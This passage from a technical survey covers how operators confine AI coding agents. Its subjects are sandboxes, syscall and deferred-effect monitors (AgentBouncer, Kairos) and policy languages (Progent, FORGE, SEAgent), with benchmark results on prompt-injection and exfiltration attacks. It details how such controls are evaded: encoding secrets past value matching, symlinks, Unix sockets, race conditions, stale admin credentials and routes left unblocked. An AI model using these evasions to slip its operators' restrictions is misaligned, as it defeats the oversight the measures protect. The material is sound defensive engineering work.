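Widening the boundary also requires a longer list of allowed hosts, because the harness has to contact the model's vendor and, in the running example, the issue tracker. A container firewall that allows those connections allows them for every process inside, so a test could send source code to the tracker. To prevent this, the operator can run the shell sandbox inside the container and let it reach only the two approved hosts. In some containers, the Linux sandbox works only in a weaker mode, which Anthropic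 recommends only when the container itself provides the necessary isolation.

The sandbox runtime is stricter than the shell sandbox when its configuration is missing. It still starts, but blocks all network access and most writes. It won't start if the settings file is invalid. By default, it protects some sensitive files in the project folder, such as git hooks. On Linux, however, it lists the protected files only at launch, so the list doesn't cover a code repository the agent creates during the session.

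If a sandboxed agent can write to the harness's configuration, it can add a hook that runs with full access the next time someone starts Claude Code without the sandbox. NVIDIA's guide therefore treats protecting configuration files as mandatory, even inside the project folder. It recommends that the harness not let users approve changes to these files at a prompt, so that people can change them only by editing them directly.

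### Where system calls lose their meaning

A boundary has broad reach but less context than a call check. A call check can compare a refund with the customer's order, but the kernel receives only requests to open files and connect to addresses. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can produce system calls that look the same. Both connect to a numerical address, and the content is usually encrypted. A boundary that works from the address alone can't detect whether the connection publishes a secret.

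The boundary can also miss routes at its own level. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes problems encountered in building a sandbox that intercepted system calls. One was overlooking indirect paths to a resource, the same error as denying web_fetch but not the browser. A current example is the Unix socket, a channel through which programs on one machine exchange messages. A process that can't open a protected file may be able to get its contents through a socket from a program with more access. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands use the socket of the container service Docker in effect gives them access to the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Unix sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter.

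Garfinkel also listed race conditions, where something changes between the check and the use, and the side effects of refusing a system call. Both problems appear again in AgentBouncer.

### Judging system calls with a model

AgentBouncer runs a coding agent's tools in a container and uses a language model to judge system calls that a fixed rule can't settle.

1. A Linux feature called seccomp pauses each relevant system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container.
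2. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the call reads or writes.
3. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a fixed profile of 60 permitted patterns, and then for a broader permission that the model granted earlier in the run.
4. If it finds none, the model decides whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe. The less clearly the task needs an access, the more certain the model has to be that the access is safe.
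5. A refused call fails with a permission error, and the rest of the tool's work can continue. The agent receives an explanation.

To recover the lost context, AgentBouncer lets processes connect only to addresses within the container and to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and gives the model its full address and content. In one attack, a hidden program read a configuration file and tried to send it to an unrelated host. The model often allowed the read, which is harmless by itself, but blocked every attempt to send the file.

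Joos and Pradel tested 85 harmful goals, delivering each in four ways: an instruction in the task description, a tool with a hidden function, a planted script that the task told the agent to run, and code that ran with the project's tests. They combined the resulting 340 attacks with ordinary programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the judge. They compared AgentBouncer with other defences, which they adapted to the same agent.

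| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Drift | A model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | A model judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | A model judges events after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% |
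| AgentBouncer, fixed profile only | Fixed rules for system calls | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | Fixed rules and a model judge system calls | 10.6% | 72.9% |

Drift stopped none of the attacks in which a tool, a planted script or the project's tests hid the harmful action, because the tool call looked normal. AgentSentinel could detect such actions only after they happened. In 24 attacks, it killed the responsible process after the attack had achieved its full effect. To prevent an effect, a boundary must block the action before the kernel carries it out.

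AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. Most of the wrong refusals in the attack runs concerned a file that lists the machine's users. Some programs, such as the one that lists a folder's contents, try to read this file to display user names, and show numbers if they can't. The average time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds, and the cost of running the models rose by 38%, or less than half a cent. The model judged only about 8 of roughly 28,000 requests per task.

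Thirty-six attacks succeeded, most of them involving an action that isn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a sensitive file and doing nothing with it. More seriously, 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell startup file got through, because the model's input identified the file to be changed but not the content to be written. In two cases, the model had allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to the whole folder, which also covered a later read that was part of an attack. Reused decisions also create a race condition, since the agent might change a script after the model has approved running it. AgentBouncer would still check any new access the changed script needs.

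For the two-host restriction, the operator could add both hosts to the fixed profile, but by default the model would judge requests to other hosts, and a convincing explanation in the task could influence its judgement. Attacks that placed text in the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. Joos and Pradel's results therefore support AgentBouncer for catching harmful actions that nobody wrote a rule for, but a fixed host list in the proxy would still be the better control for this restriction. AgentBouncer also doesn't cover web_fetch if that tool runs in the harness, outside the container.

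### Delaying a decision until its consequences appear

Some actions look harmless until a later step. Suppose a web page contains instructions for the agent to install a git hook that will run at the next commit. The hook may steal a password when it runs, but refusing every hook would block legitimate work, since many projects use them. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can hold the change and wait for more evidence.

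Kairos runs the entire agent in a small virtual machine. File changes in the project folder, network requests and the conversation with the user all pass through a monitor on the host machine. For each effect e, the monitor first applies a policy that the operator writes:

- refuse e if an explicit rule forbids it;
- release e if the values that determine what it does come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination;
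- defer e otherwise.

The monitor applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can see. It can hold a request that changes something on a remote server and give the agent a placeholder reply. It can't defer a request for information, because the agent needs the real answer, so it has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. A second language model uses the task and the record of what happened to decide whether to release each deferred effect. If the git hook tries to send out a key during the delay, that attempt counts as evidence against releasing the hook, and Kairos discards it before it reaches the real project folder.

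The second model cannot override a refusal by the policy, so an operator could write a rule that refuses every host except the two approved ones. Text that misled the model would then not get a third host approved.

Hempel and colleagues tested the decision method on three benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. One of them, AutoDojo, also rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence.

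| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

For AgentDyn and AutoDojo, the figures without Kairos come from the benchmarks' own publications. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plans as it learns more, and Kairos disrupted legitimate work more there once an attack was under way. Agents completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Placeholder replies were the main difficulty, because later steps often depended on something that hadn't happened yet. On AgentDojo, the second model used 17.7% more tokens (the units of text that models process) in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack.

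These benchmarks didn't test the virtual machine's boundary. Their tools exist only in a simulation, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor. The adapter supplied the tool's name and arguments, which a real boundary doesn't receive. The results show that the policy and the delayed decisions work well when the monitor has that information, but not how well they would work if it received only file operations and web requests. In separate timing tests, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each web request.

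Hempel and colleagues call the missing information a semantic gap. Kairos narrows it by storing sensitive values that the agent has read and searching outgoing data for them. Every request still passes through the monitor, but if the agent encodes a password before sending it, the value no longer matches the stored one and the monitor may not detect it.

Both systems completed far fewer tasks when they refused everything that a fixed policy couldn't settle. Without the second model, Kairos completed 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks instead of 85.1%, and AgentBouncer's completion rate fell from 72.9% to 8.2%. These results are evidence against writing every restriction as a fixed low-level rule. They are weaker evidence against using such a rule for the two-host restriction, which needs only the name of the host. "Do not publish a secret" depends on where data came from and what it means,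 so enforcing it requires data tracking, a reviewer, or an agent that never receives the secret.

### Enforcing the restriction at the service

A local boundary can block all contact with the issue tracker, but once it lets a call through, it can't control what the tracker's server does next. If the operator runs the server, they can stop it from fetching attachments from URLs or put it behind a firewall that lets it connect only to the two approved hosts. If another company runs it and offers no such setting, the operator has to check the URL before the call leaves the harness, or take the tool away from the agent.

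Enforcing a restriction at a service works best when the resource is an account or data that the service controls, because the service can check every request, whether it comes from the shell, the browser or another server. If the agent's only login doesn't permit closing bug reports, every route to closing one fails. The operator still has to make sure the agent can't obtain a login with more permissions, for example from a file on the developer's machine.

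One way to limit what running code can reach is to keep credentials outside the environment where it runs. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and gives the agent a more limited credential for the repository. NVIDIA also recommends supplying secrets without sharing them with the agent. The agent can still misuse the access the limited credential permits, but it can't copy the original token and use it elsewhere.

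He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply the idea to agents that change cloud systems. The agent has no lasting permission to make changes. It proposes an action, such as opening one port in a firewall, and a separate service reviews the proposal and signs a certificate. When the agent is ready to act, a broker checks that:

- the signature is valid, the certificate is still in force and nobody has used it before;
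- the requested operation, target and settings match the certificate;
- the policy hasn't changed and nobody has withdrawn the approval;
- the system being changed hasn't altered in a way that makes the approval out of date;
- the cloud service, or a proxy that all changes must pass through, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

If every check succeeds, the broker obtains a short-lived credential for that action and carries it out. If someone shut down the affected part of the network after the review but before the change, the broker would refuse to open the port, whereas an agent with a permanent credential could still open it.

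He and Yu state that the design depends on the cloud service rejecting changes from any identity outside the broker's path. Otherwise, an agent that finds an old administrator's password that still works can bypass the broker.

Controls at the service can't stop the agent from contacting a stranger's server, because that server will accept the request. The two-host restriction therefore needs a network boundary around the agent as well as a limit on the tracker. One workable arrangement puts the agent, its browser and its subagents in a container with a firewall, and runs the shell in a stricter sandbox inside that container. It also adds a permission rule for web_fetch and limits where the tracker's server can connect. The operator then has to keep the same two host names consistent in four places.

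## Deriving every tool's rules from one policy

If an operator adds a host to one of these four lists and forgets the others, the package installer may fail, or the agent may be able to use one tool to reach a host that the other tools block. The operator can avoid this by writing the restriction once, in terms of effects and resources, and translating it for each enforcer. An enforcer is any program or service that applies a rule, such as the harness, the sandbox's proxy, the container's firewall or the issue tracker's server.

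### From a call to its effects

Let P be the set of permitted pairs of an effect and a resource. P contains everything the agent is free to do, such as reading and writing the project's files, but only two pairs for HTTP requests:

```
(HTTP request, docs.example.com)
(HTTP request, packages.example.com)
```

For each call c, let a(c) be the set of pairs that the call may produce. This is Zhou and Zhang's translation α applied to a single call, and it includes everything that could happen, not just what usually does. The enforcer permits the call if

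a(c) ⊆ P

and refuses it if any pair lies outside P. If nobody knows what a call may do, the enforcer refuses it or asks a person.

| Call | Hosts in a(c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| web_fetch, for a page on docs.example.com | docs.example.com | Permit |
| issue_tracker, attaching a file from docs.example.com | docs.example.com | Permit |
| issue_tracker, attaching a file from a third host | The third host | Refuse |
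| shell, for any command, without a sandbox | Every host | Refuse |

The decision depends only on a(c), so if a(c₁) = a(c₂), the two calls get the same decision, whichever tools they use. This is the consistency condition, and it holds for the first two rows of the table.

The guarantee is only as good as the mapping. Let t(c) be the pairs that a call actually produces. If t(c) ⊆ a(c) for every call, then every permitted call satisfies

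t(c) ⊆ a(c) ⊆ P

and no permitted call has a forbidden effect. Suppose, though, that docs.example.com redirects a request to another host. The first inclusion fails, and the enforcer permits a forbidden request without anyone noticing. A mapping that lists too much has the opposite fault and blocks legitimate work. The shell's row in the table is correct, but it would stop the agent from running any tests at all.

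A resource boundary solves this by reducing what the call can do. If all of a call's effects have to pass a boundary that lets through only the pairs in B, the enforcer can permit the call when

a(c) ∩ B ⊆ P

If a sandbox forwards requests only to the two approved hosts, every shell command meets this condition for HTTP. For write_file, a(c) must include anything a program might do when it later runs the file. The operator can either run those programs in the sandbox too or treat the write_file call as able to contact any host.

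### The two-host policy in each enforcer

The operator's record of the policy might look like this:

```
effect:      HTTP request, by any program acting for the agent
permitted:   docs.example.com, packages.example.com
exceptions:  the harness itself, to the model's vendor
             the harness itself, to the issue tracker
otherwise:   refuse
```

A script or a careful person then turns the record into a rule for each enforcer.

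| Tool or traffic | Enforcer | Derived rule |
|---|---|---|
| web_fetch | Harness | Allow the two hosts, check redirects against the same list, and refuse everything else |
| shell, including tests | Sandbox proxy | Forward requests to the two hosts, with no prompts for others and no retries outside the sandbox |
| browser | The same proxy | Forward requests to the two hosts, whether they come from the page or its scripts |
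| issue_tracker | The tracker's server | Fetch attachments only from the two hosts |
| spawn_agent | Harness and container | Start each subagent with the same rules, inside the same boundaries |
| The harness's own connections | Container firewall | Allow the two hosts, the model's vendor and the issue tracker |

The firewall's list has four hosts and the proxy's has two, and both are correct. A request from the shell passes the proxy and then the firewall, so only a host on both lists is reachable. In general, if Aᵢ is what enforcer i lets through, each route needs

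A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ⊆ P

where the enforcers are those on that route. The browser must have no way out except through the proxy, or it could use the firewall's two extra hosts. On the issue tracker's route, the server's own rule is the only one that applies to the attachment request, so that rule has to be right by itself.

Some enforcers can't express the policy exactly. For example, the tracker may offer only a switch that turns attachments by URL on or off. The operator should then turn them off and note the reason in the record, even though this also blocks attachments from the documentation site.

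### How published systems express a policy

Researchers have built several systems that apply one policy to many tools, and these differ in how closely their rules depend on tool names. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules about a tool's name and the values of its arguments. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(Q) is the set of calls that the rules Q allow, new rules Q′ take effect automatically only if

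A(Q′) ⊆ A(Q)

Any other change needs approval. This comparison is made by a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once. Injected text may lead the language model to propose wider rules, but it can't make the solver classify them as narrower.

Progent lowered the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every request for wider rules, to simulate a careless user. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, which cut the share to 2.5% without any later changes.

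Progent compares calls, not effects, so it counts letting the browser open a page on an approved host as an expansion even if web_fetch can already reach that host. Its default refusal message includes the instruction to "try other tools or arguments". That is reasonable if the rules for the other tools cover the same effect, but otherwise it encourages the agent to look for a route that isn't blocked.

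An operator can give Progent fixed rules that apply to every task and rank above the drafted ones. Progent applies the drafted rules to any call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid. If the fixed rules allow the two approved hosts but don't forbid others, a drafted rule can still allow a third. To prevent this, the operator has to forbid all other hosts in the fixed rules.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, come closer to rules about resources. Their system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. One of their rules controls access to a US government drug database by its host name. In the same style, the two-host policy would be roughly:

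```
Approved("docs.example.com").
Approved("packages.example.com").
Deny(a) :- queries(a, host), not Approved(host).
```

The last line denies any action a that queries a host missing from the list, and it names no tool. FORGE checks calls when an agent framework hands them to a tool. It also checks requests that a tool's own code makes through two common Python HTTP libraries, so a tool can't avoid the rule by sending the request itself.

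FORGE's rules can also refer to kinds of effect. For AgentDojo, the operator gives each consequential tool an effect class, such as deletion or cancellation. FORGE refuses a call unless the user's request asks for that class of effect, so two tools that delete things need the same consent. For most effects, the policy also checks the target, because a user who asks the agent to delete one file hasn't agreed to the deletion of another.

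Palumbo and colleagues combined this policy with a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with the repeated request alone and in 0.9% with FORGE added. The agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks without FORGE and 62.5% with it.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee enforcement only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. FORGE does not check a program that opens a network connection without using either of the two libraries. In a demonstration with a coding agent, FORGE stopped the agent from publishing code until security scans had passed. It detected publication by looking for "git push" in the shell command, so the rule has the same weakness as any other that matches command text.

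The third system, SEAgent, attaches labels to tools. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use five:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external, physical |
| Kind of action | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Trustworthiness of its output | Trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy of its output | General, personal |

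A policy describes a flow of information between labelled tools. One policy blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unfiltered material from an external source. It applies to every tool with those labels, including any the operator adds later. Another policy, against leaking personal data, specifies the email tool by name, so it wouldn't stop the agent from posting the same data through a chat tool.

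On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues tested ordinary tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks because the labels didn't suit them. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. Changing Wikipedia's label to "trusted" would have allowed both tasks.

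Ji and colleagues mostly avoid rules about arguments because an attacker may influence the values. This matters little for a restriction on hosts, because the harness sends the request to whatever host the argument names, so a check on that value works whoever chose it. SEAgent's rule language can match a URL, and the two-host policy would need that feature because pages fetched by the same tool have the same labels, whether or not their host is approved.

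Millstone and colleagues' gateway relies least on tool names, because it translates each call into an operation on a particular resource before applying the policy.

| Work | What the rules refer to | Main result | A shell or similar tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tool names and argument values | AgentDojo attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Rules can match only the command's text |
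| Palumbo and colleagues | Hosts, effect classes and earlier events | AgentDojo attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Covers some requests made by code, and matches text for others |
| Ji and colleagues | Labels on tools and the flow between them | AgentDojo attacks fell from 39.1% to 0% | Every command has the same labels |
| Millstone and colleagues | Operations on resources | Failures on two simulated business services fell from 57.6% to 0.2% | Not covered unless the call goes through the gateway |

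The results can't be used to rank the systems because the starting rates and test conditions differ. They are also weak evidence about coding agents. AgentDojo's tasks concern banking, travel, Slack and office work, where most tools have a narrow purpose and arguments that show what a call will do. None of the four systems can compute a(c) for an arbitrary shell command, so an operator who adopts one still needs a sandbox for the shell.

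### Errors in the translation

Palumbo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could translate an airline's written policy on bookings, refunds and cancellations into Datalog. They produced five translations and revised each until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision in a set of recorded runs. They then used each one in 15 new runs. Two succeeded in all 15, and the others in 14, 13 and 10.

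Most of the failures came from translations that required a particular reason for every cancellation, although the airline's policy requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. In the recorded runs that Palumbo and colleagues examined, the agent tried to cancel three bookings, and all three attempts broke the policy. A rule that refused every cancellation would therefore have matched the judge's decision each time.

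An operator who translates the two-host policy can make the same mistake. A proxy that blocks all traffic correctly blocks every unapproved host, so the operator also has to test that it allows docs.example.com and packages.example.com.

### Leaving one narrow route open

A permitted effect needs only one open route, so the policy doesn't require every tool to reach every permitted host. The operator can leave one narrow, well-checked route open and close the rest. In the running example, the agent reads the documentation with web_fetch, and only the package installer needs the package index. The operator could therefore allow web_fetch to reach only docs.example.com and the shell to reach only packages.example.com.

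A request for a documentation page would then succeed from web_fetch and fail from the shell, which breaks the condition that calls with the same pairs get the same decision. That condition is a convenient way to achieve consistency, but the operator doesn't need it here. Both lists lie within P and together they cover it, so the agent can produce every permitted effect and no forbidden one.

Closing the shell's route to docs.example.com also improves security, because a program in the shell can submit data as well as fetch pages. For example, it could post source code as a public comment. Although web_fetch can't submit data this way, its requests still need checking because an address can itself carry data. In FORGE's AgentDojo policy, once untrusted material has influenced a page request, the address must come from the user or the operator's records. Otherwise, the user must have asked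 for browsing and the address must contain no data from the session.

A refusal should identify the route that is open, because unequal treatment can confuse an agent that doesn't know which one is. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with a group of agents that answered questions about drug safety. Only one agent was allowed to query the government drug database, and it needed a supervisor's approval in each session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. Each refusal named the tool for requesting approval, and the agents used it and continued. They reached the correct answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

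### A partial version in Claude Code

Claude Code derives some of its sandbox's limits from its permission rules. According to Anthropic, a WebFetch rule that names a domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of allowed or denied hosts. A rule that names only the tool leaves those lists unchanged.

| Rule | Effect on WebFetch | Effect on sandboxed shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Allow WebFetch for docs.example.com | Fetches from that host without a prompt | Adds the host to the allowed list |
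| Deny WebFetch for a named host | Refuses that host | Adds the host to the denied list |
| Allow WebFetch, bare | Fetches from any host without a prompt | None |
| Deny WebFetch, bare | Removes the tool | None |

A bare deny rule on WebFetch therefore doesn't stop the agent from reaching the web through the shell. It also doesn't stop the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages that Claude Code's Artifact tool publishes on claude.ai. A rule about a resource covers more than one tool. A deny rule for a domain also applies to the shell, and one for claude.ai also stops the agent from reading artifacts.

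This link can also give sandboxed commands access that the operator didn't intend. If a user approves a blog in a WebFetch prompt and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a domain rule, which also lets sandboxed commands contact the blog. For the same reason, the operator can't use a domain rule to let only WebFetch reach the documentation site. They could instead allow WebFetch with a rule that names no domain and add a hook that blocks fetches from any other host, since a hook's block overrides an allow rule.

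An Edit rule likewise covers all the built-in tools that edit files. When a shell command redirects its output into a file, Claude Code checks that file as if the agent had edited it directly. Claude Code also merges the paths from its file rules into the sandbox's configuration, so the operating system applies them to scripts that open files themselves. It doesn't merge sandbox paths back into the file rules, so an operator who wants one entry to cover both should write it as a permission rule. Neither kind of entry limits the browser or the issue tracker's server.

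Claude Code collects permission rules from the organisation's managed settings, the user's settings, the project's settings and the command line. A deny rule in any of these overrides an allow rule in any other, apart from the case of a mod on an unmanaged machine. If Allowᵢ and Denyᵢ are the calls that the rules in source i match, and no ask rules apply, the rules allow

(Allow₁ ∪ … ∪ Allowₙ) \ (Deny₁ ∪ … ∪ Denyₙ)

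This protects a denylist, because no source can cancel another's denial. An allowlist is less protected, because any source can add a third host, and a blanket denial would also block the two approved hosts. An organisation can prevent such additions by making its managed settings the only source of permission rules. To guard against rules that come with someone else's project, Claude Code applies the project's deny rules immediately but ignores its allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder.

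Claude Code checks a symbolic link's target as well as its name, so a link in the project folder can't get the agent past a deny rule on the user's login keys. When a tool later opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place, in case the link changed after the check. In earlier versions on macOS and Linux, the agent could get past a deny rule written with a linked folder's name by using the folder's real location.

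### How separate lists drift apart

Even within one product, two enforcers can parse the same text differently. For example, Anthropic's June documentation describes different path syntaxes for permission rules and sandbox settings.

| Path as written | In a permission rule | In a sandbox setting |
|---|---|---|
| /secrets, in the project's settings | The project's secrets folder | A secrets folder at the top of the file system |
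| /secrets, in the user's settings | A secrets folder inside Claude Code's own settings folder | A secrets folder at the top of the file system |

An operator who copies a path from one list to the other may protect a folder that doesn't exist. Some permission rules also look correct but do nothing. For example, Claude Code accepts a rule that denies the search tool Grep access to a folder, but never checks searches against it. The operator has to write a Read rule instead.

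The enforcers may also resolve conflicts between rules differently. In Claude Code's permission rules, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. In its sandbox settings, a folder the operator allows for reading stays readable even inside a folder they deny. SEAgent tries its most specific policies first and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow policy can override a broad denial. An operator who copies two rules into all three may get different decisions about the same file or call, so the translation has to preserve the decision, even if that means writing different rules for each.

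Merging settings can widen a list without anyone editing the original. Claude Code combines the sandbox's file lists from every settings file. Organisations can restrict the lists of readable folders and allowed hosts to entries from their managed settings, but as of June they couldn't do this for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so developers could always add to it.

Suppose a developer's tests fail in the sandbox, so the developer adds the test command to this list. The tests now pass, but they can also contact any host. The rules for web_fetch and the proxy still name only two hosts, so someone reviewing the host lists would find nothing wrong. Approvals during a session also create exceptions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can request an additional host for a single command, and the classifier reviews the request. SEAgent writes a permanent allow policy when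 a user chooses to always allow a flow of information.

The operator should enter any lasting exception in the policy record and derive the rules again, so that every enforcer's rules reflect it. The operator can then compare the rules in force with the derived ones, using Progent's test of whether one set allows only calls that the other allows. If the rules in force are narrower, some legitimate work may be failing. If they allow calls that the derived rules don't, someone has added an exception that isn't in the record, or the translation is wrong.

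## Keeping the restriction intact when tools are added

Comparing the rules in force with the policy record can reveal an edited rule but not a new tool. Suppose someone connects a calendar service to the coding agent. The record and the rules derived from it still list two hosts, but if the calendar service can send HTTP requests, the agent has gained a route that no rule covers.

In the earlier notation, the set of routes to the forbidden effect grows from R(e) to

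R′(e) = R(e) ∪ N

where N contains every route that needs the new tool, including chains that combine it with older tools. Rules that covered R(e) still prevent the effect only if they happen to cover N as well.

### Events that open a new route

| Event | Example in the coding agent | Why existing rules may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New built-in tool | The harness gains a page-preview tool | The rules for web_fetch don't name it |
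| New MCP server | A project's settings include a server | Nobody has reviewed its tools |
| Changed tool list on a connected server | The issue tracker adds a tool that forwards reports | The operator reviewed the old list |
| Tools loaded on demand | The model searches for tools and finds a web-capture tool | The opening list doesn't include it |
| New plugin or hook | A plugin runs a command before each tool call | The model never calls it, so no call check applies |
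| Subagent with other tools | A research subagent has its own search tool | The operator reviewed only the parent's tools |
| Software update | An existing rule now covers less | The text of the rule hasn't changed |
| New feature on an existing tool | The issue tracker accepts a callback address | The tool's name is already on the allowlist |

Tools loaded on demand can matter a great deal. In Takashita's session, the opening list was missing most of the tools that could reach the network.

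Several of these events can happen together. Claude Code's /cd command, which only the user can run, moves a session to another folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then applies the new folder's permission rules and hooks, connects its MCP servers once the user has approved them, and loads its plugins and subagents. It disconnects the old project's servers but keeps the environment variables that the old project set, so a password stored in one of them remains available alongside the new tools. Before version 2.1.246, most of this configuration didn't load until the user resumed the session, so the update made /cd a way to add tools partway through a session. An operator can limit the command to approved folders by adding an allow rule for /cd, which makes Claude Code reject all other destinations.

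When a user moves to an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code shows a trust prompt listing the allow rules, hooks and helper commands that the folder would activate. Unattended runs started with the -p option never show such a prompt. For these runs in someone else's project, Anthropic suggests an option that ignores the project's settings files and its list of MCP servers. Another option, bare mode, skips the project's hooks, plugins, subagents and servers, but can still run some helper commands from the project's settings.

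### What a new MCP server is likely to contain

Most of these events add code that the operator didn't write. To study what such code contains, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the source of 2,562 MCP servers from a public directory and searched it for functions that use four kinds of resource.

| Kind of resource | Example of use | Servers | Share |
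|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Sending a request | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | Reading or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Loading a library directly into memory | 25 | 1% |

More than half of the servers could therefore add a route to the network. A server can also do things that its stated purpose doesn't suggest. One server for publishing blog posts ran commands on the user's machine and copied files without restriction.

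The study also claims that less popular servers carry more risk, because servers with at most ten GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls". But the popularity groups' totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they must count servers, not calls. Dividing each group's figures by its size gives a different result.

| GitHub stars | Servers | Use the network | Use system functions | Use files |
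|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

The most popular servers are the most likely to use all three kinds of resource, perhaps because larger projects contain more code. A server's popularity therefore doesn't justify skipping its review.

The search shows that a function appears in the code, but not whether an agent can trigger it or choose the destination. It skipped third-party libraries, so it may also miss requests that a server makes through them. The sample dates from mid-2025, and MCP has grown since. According to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

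### Defaults for tools nobody has reviewed

A denylist of tool names allows every new tool by default, because the tool's name isn't on the list yet. If an operator denies web_fetch, browser and issue_tracker, and a calendar tool is added later, the agent can use it. An allowlist containing only read_file, write_file and shell would block the calendar tool until someone added it to the list.

In Claude Code, deny and ask rules accept broad wildcards in tool names, but allow rules accept a wildcard only after the name of a particular MCP server.

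| Pattern | As a deny rule | As an allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | Blocks almost every tool | Ignored |
| `mcp__*` | Blocks every tool from every MCP server | Ignored |
| `mcp__github__get_*` | Blocks matching tools from one server | Allows matching tools from that server |

An overly broad deny pattern soon interrupts someone's work, but an allow pattern with the same flaw could approve tools nobody has seen. Even the narrow allow pattern in the last row covers tools that the server adds later, and whoever runs the server chooses their names, so a tool called get_report might also send the report somewhere. To approve only tools they have reviewed, an operator has to write out each full name.

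Cowork applies the same principle to its shell, which has a different name from Bash. The shell inherits a denial of the whole Bash tool but not an allowance. Cowork's own fetching tool likewise inherits a denial of the whole WebFetch tool. Anthropic describes this inheritance only for rules that deny a whole tool, so an operator shouldn't count on it for a rule that denies one command or host.

Docker's *Permissions*, a guide to the company's program for running agents, describes allow patterns that can match tools from any server. An allow rule for `read_*` covers every tool whose name starts with `read_`, including tools on servers added later. If no rule matches a call, the outcome depends on the session's mode.

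| Docker mode | Tool labelled read-only | Unknown tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Run | Ask |
| Restricted | Run | Refuse |
| Autonomous | Run | Run |

Autonomous mode is unsafe when tools are added, because a new tool can act before anyone knows it exists. Restricted mode, which is meant for unattended work, refuses unknown tools but runs any tool labelled read-only. An MCP server may supply that label for its own tools.

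An allowlist of names doesn't help when a tool gains a feature but keeps its name. The AgentScope toolkit partly addresses this by letting a tool check its own arguments and require approval even when an allow rule matches. In its example, an operator allows every call to a deployment tool while working on a test system, but the tool still requires approval before deploying to the live system. This works only if the tool's developer foresaw the dangerous case and wrote the check honestly, so it is better suited to an organisation's own tools than to tools from strangers.

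### When a server changes its tool list

The client, meaning the part of the harness that talks to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, learns about tools by requesting a list. The MCP specification allows this list to change over time. Since the July revision, the list must not depend on the connection or on earlier requests over it, but it may depend on the login sent with the request. An operator should therefore request the list with the agent's own login, because an administrator's login could return a different list.

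The current specification handles changes in four steps.

1. The client fetches the tool list, which comes with a suggested time for keeping a copy.
2. If the client wants to hear about changes, it opens a long-lived stream and asks for notices about tools.
3. When the list changes, a server that offers these notices should send one on that stream.
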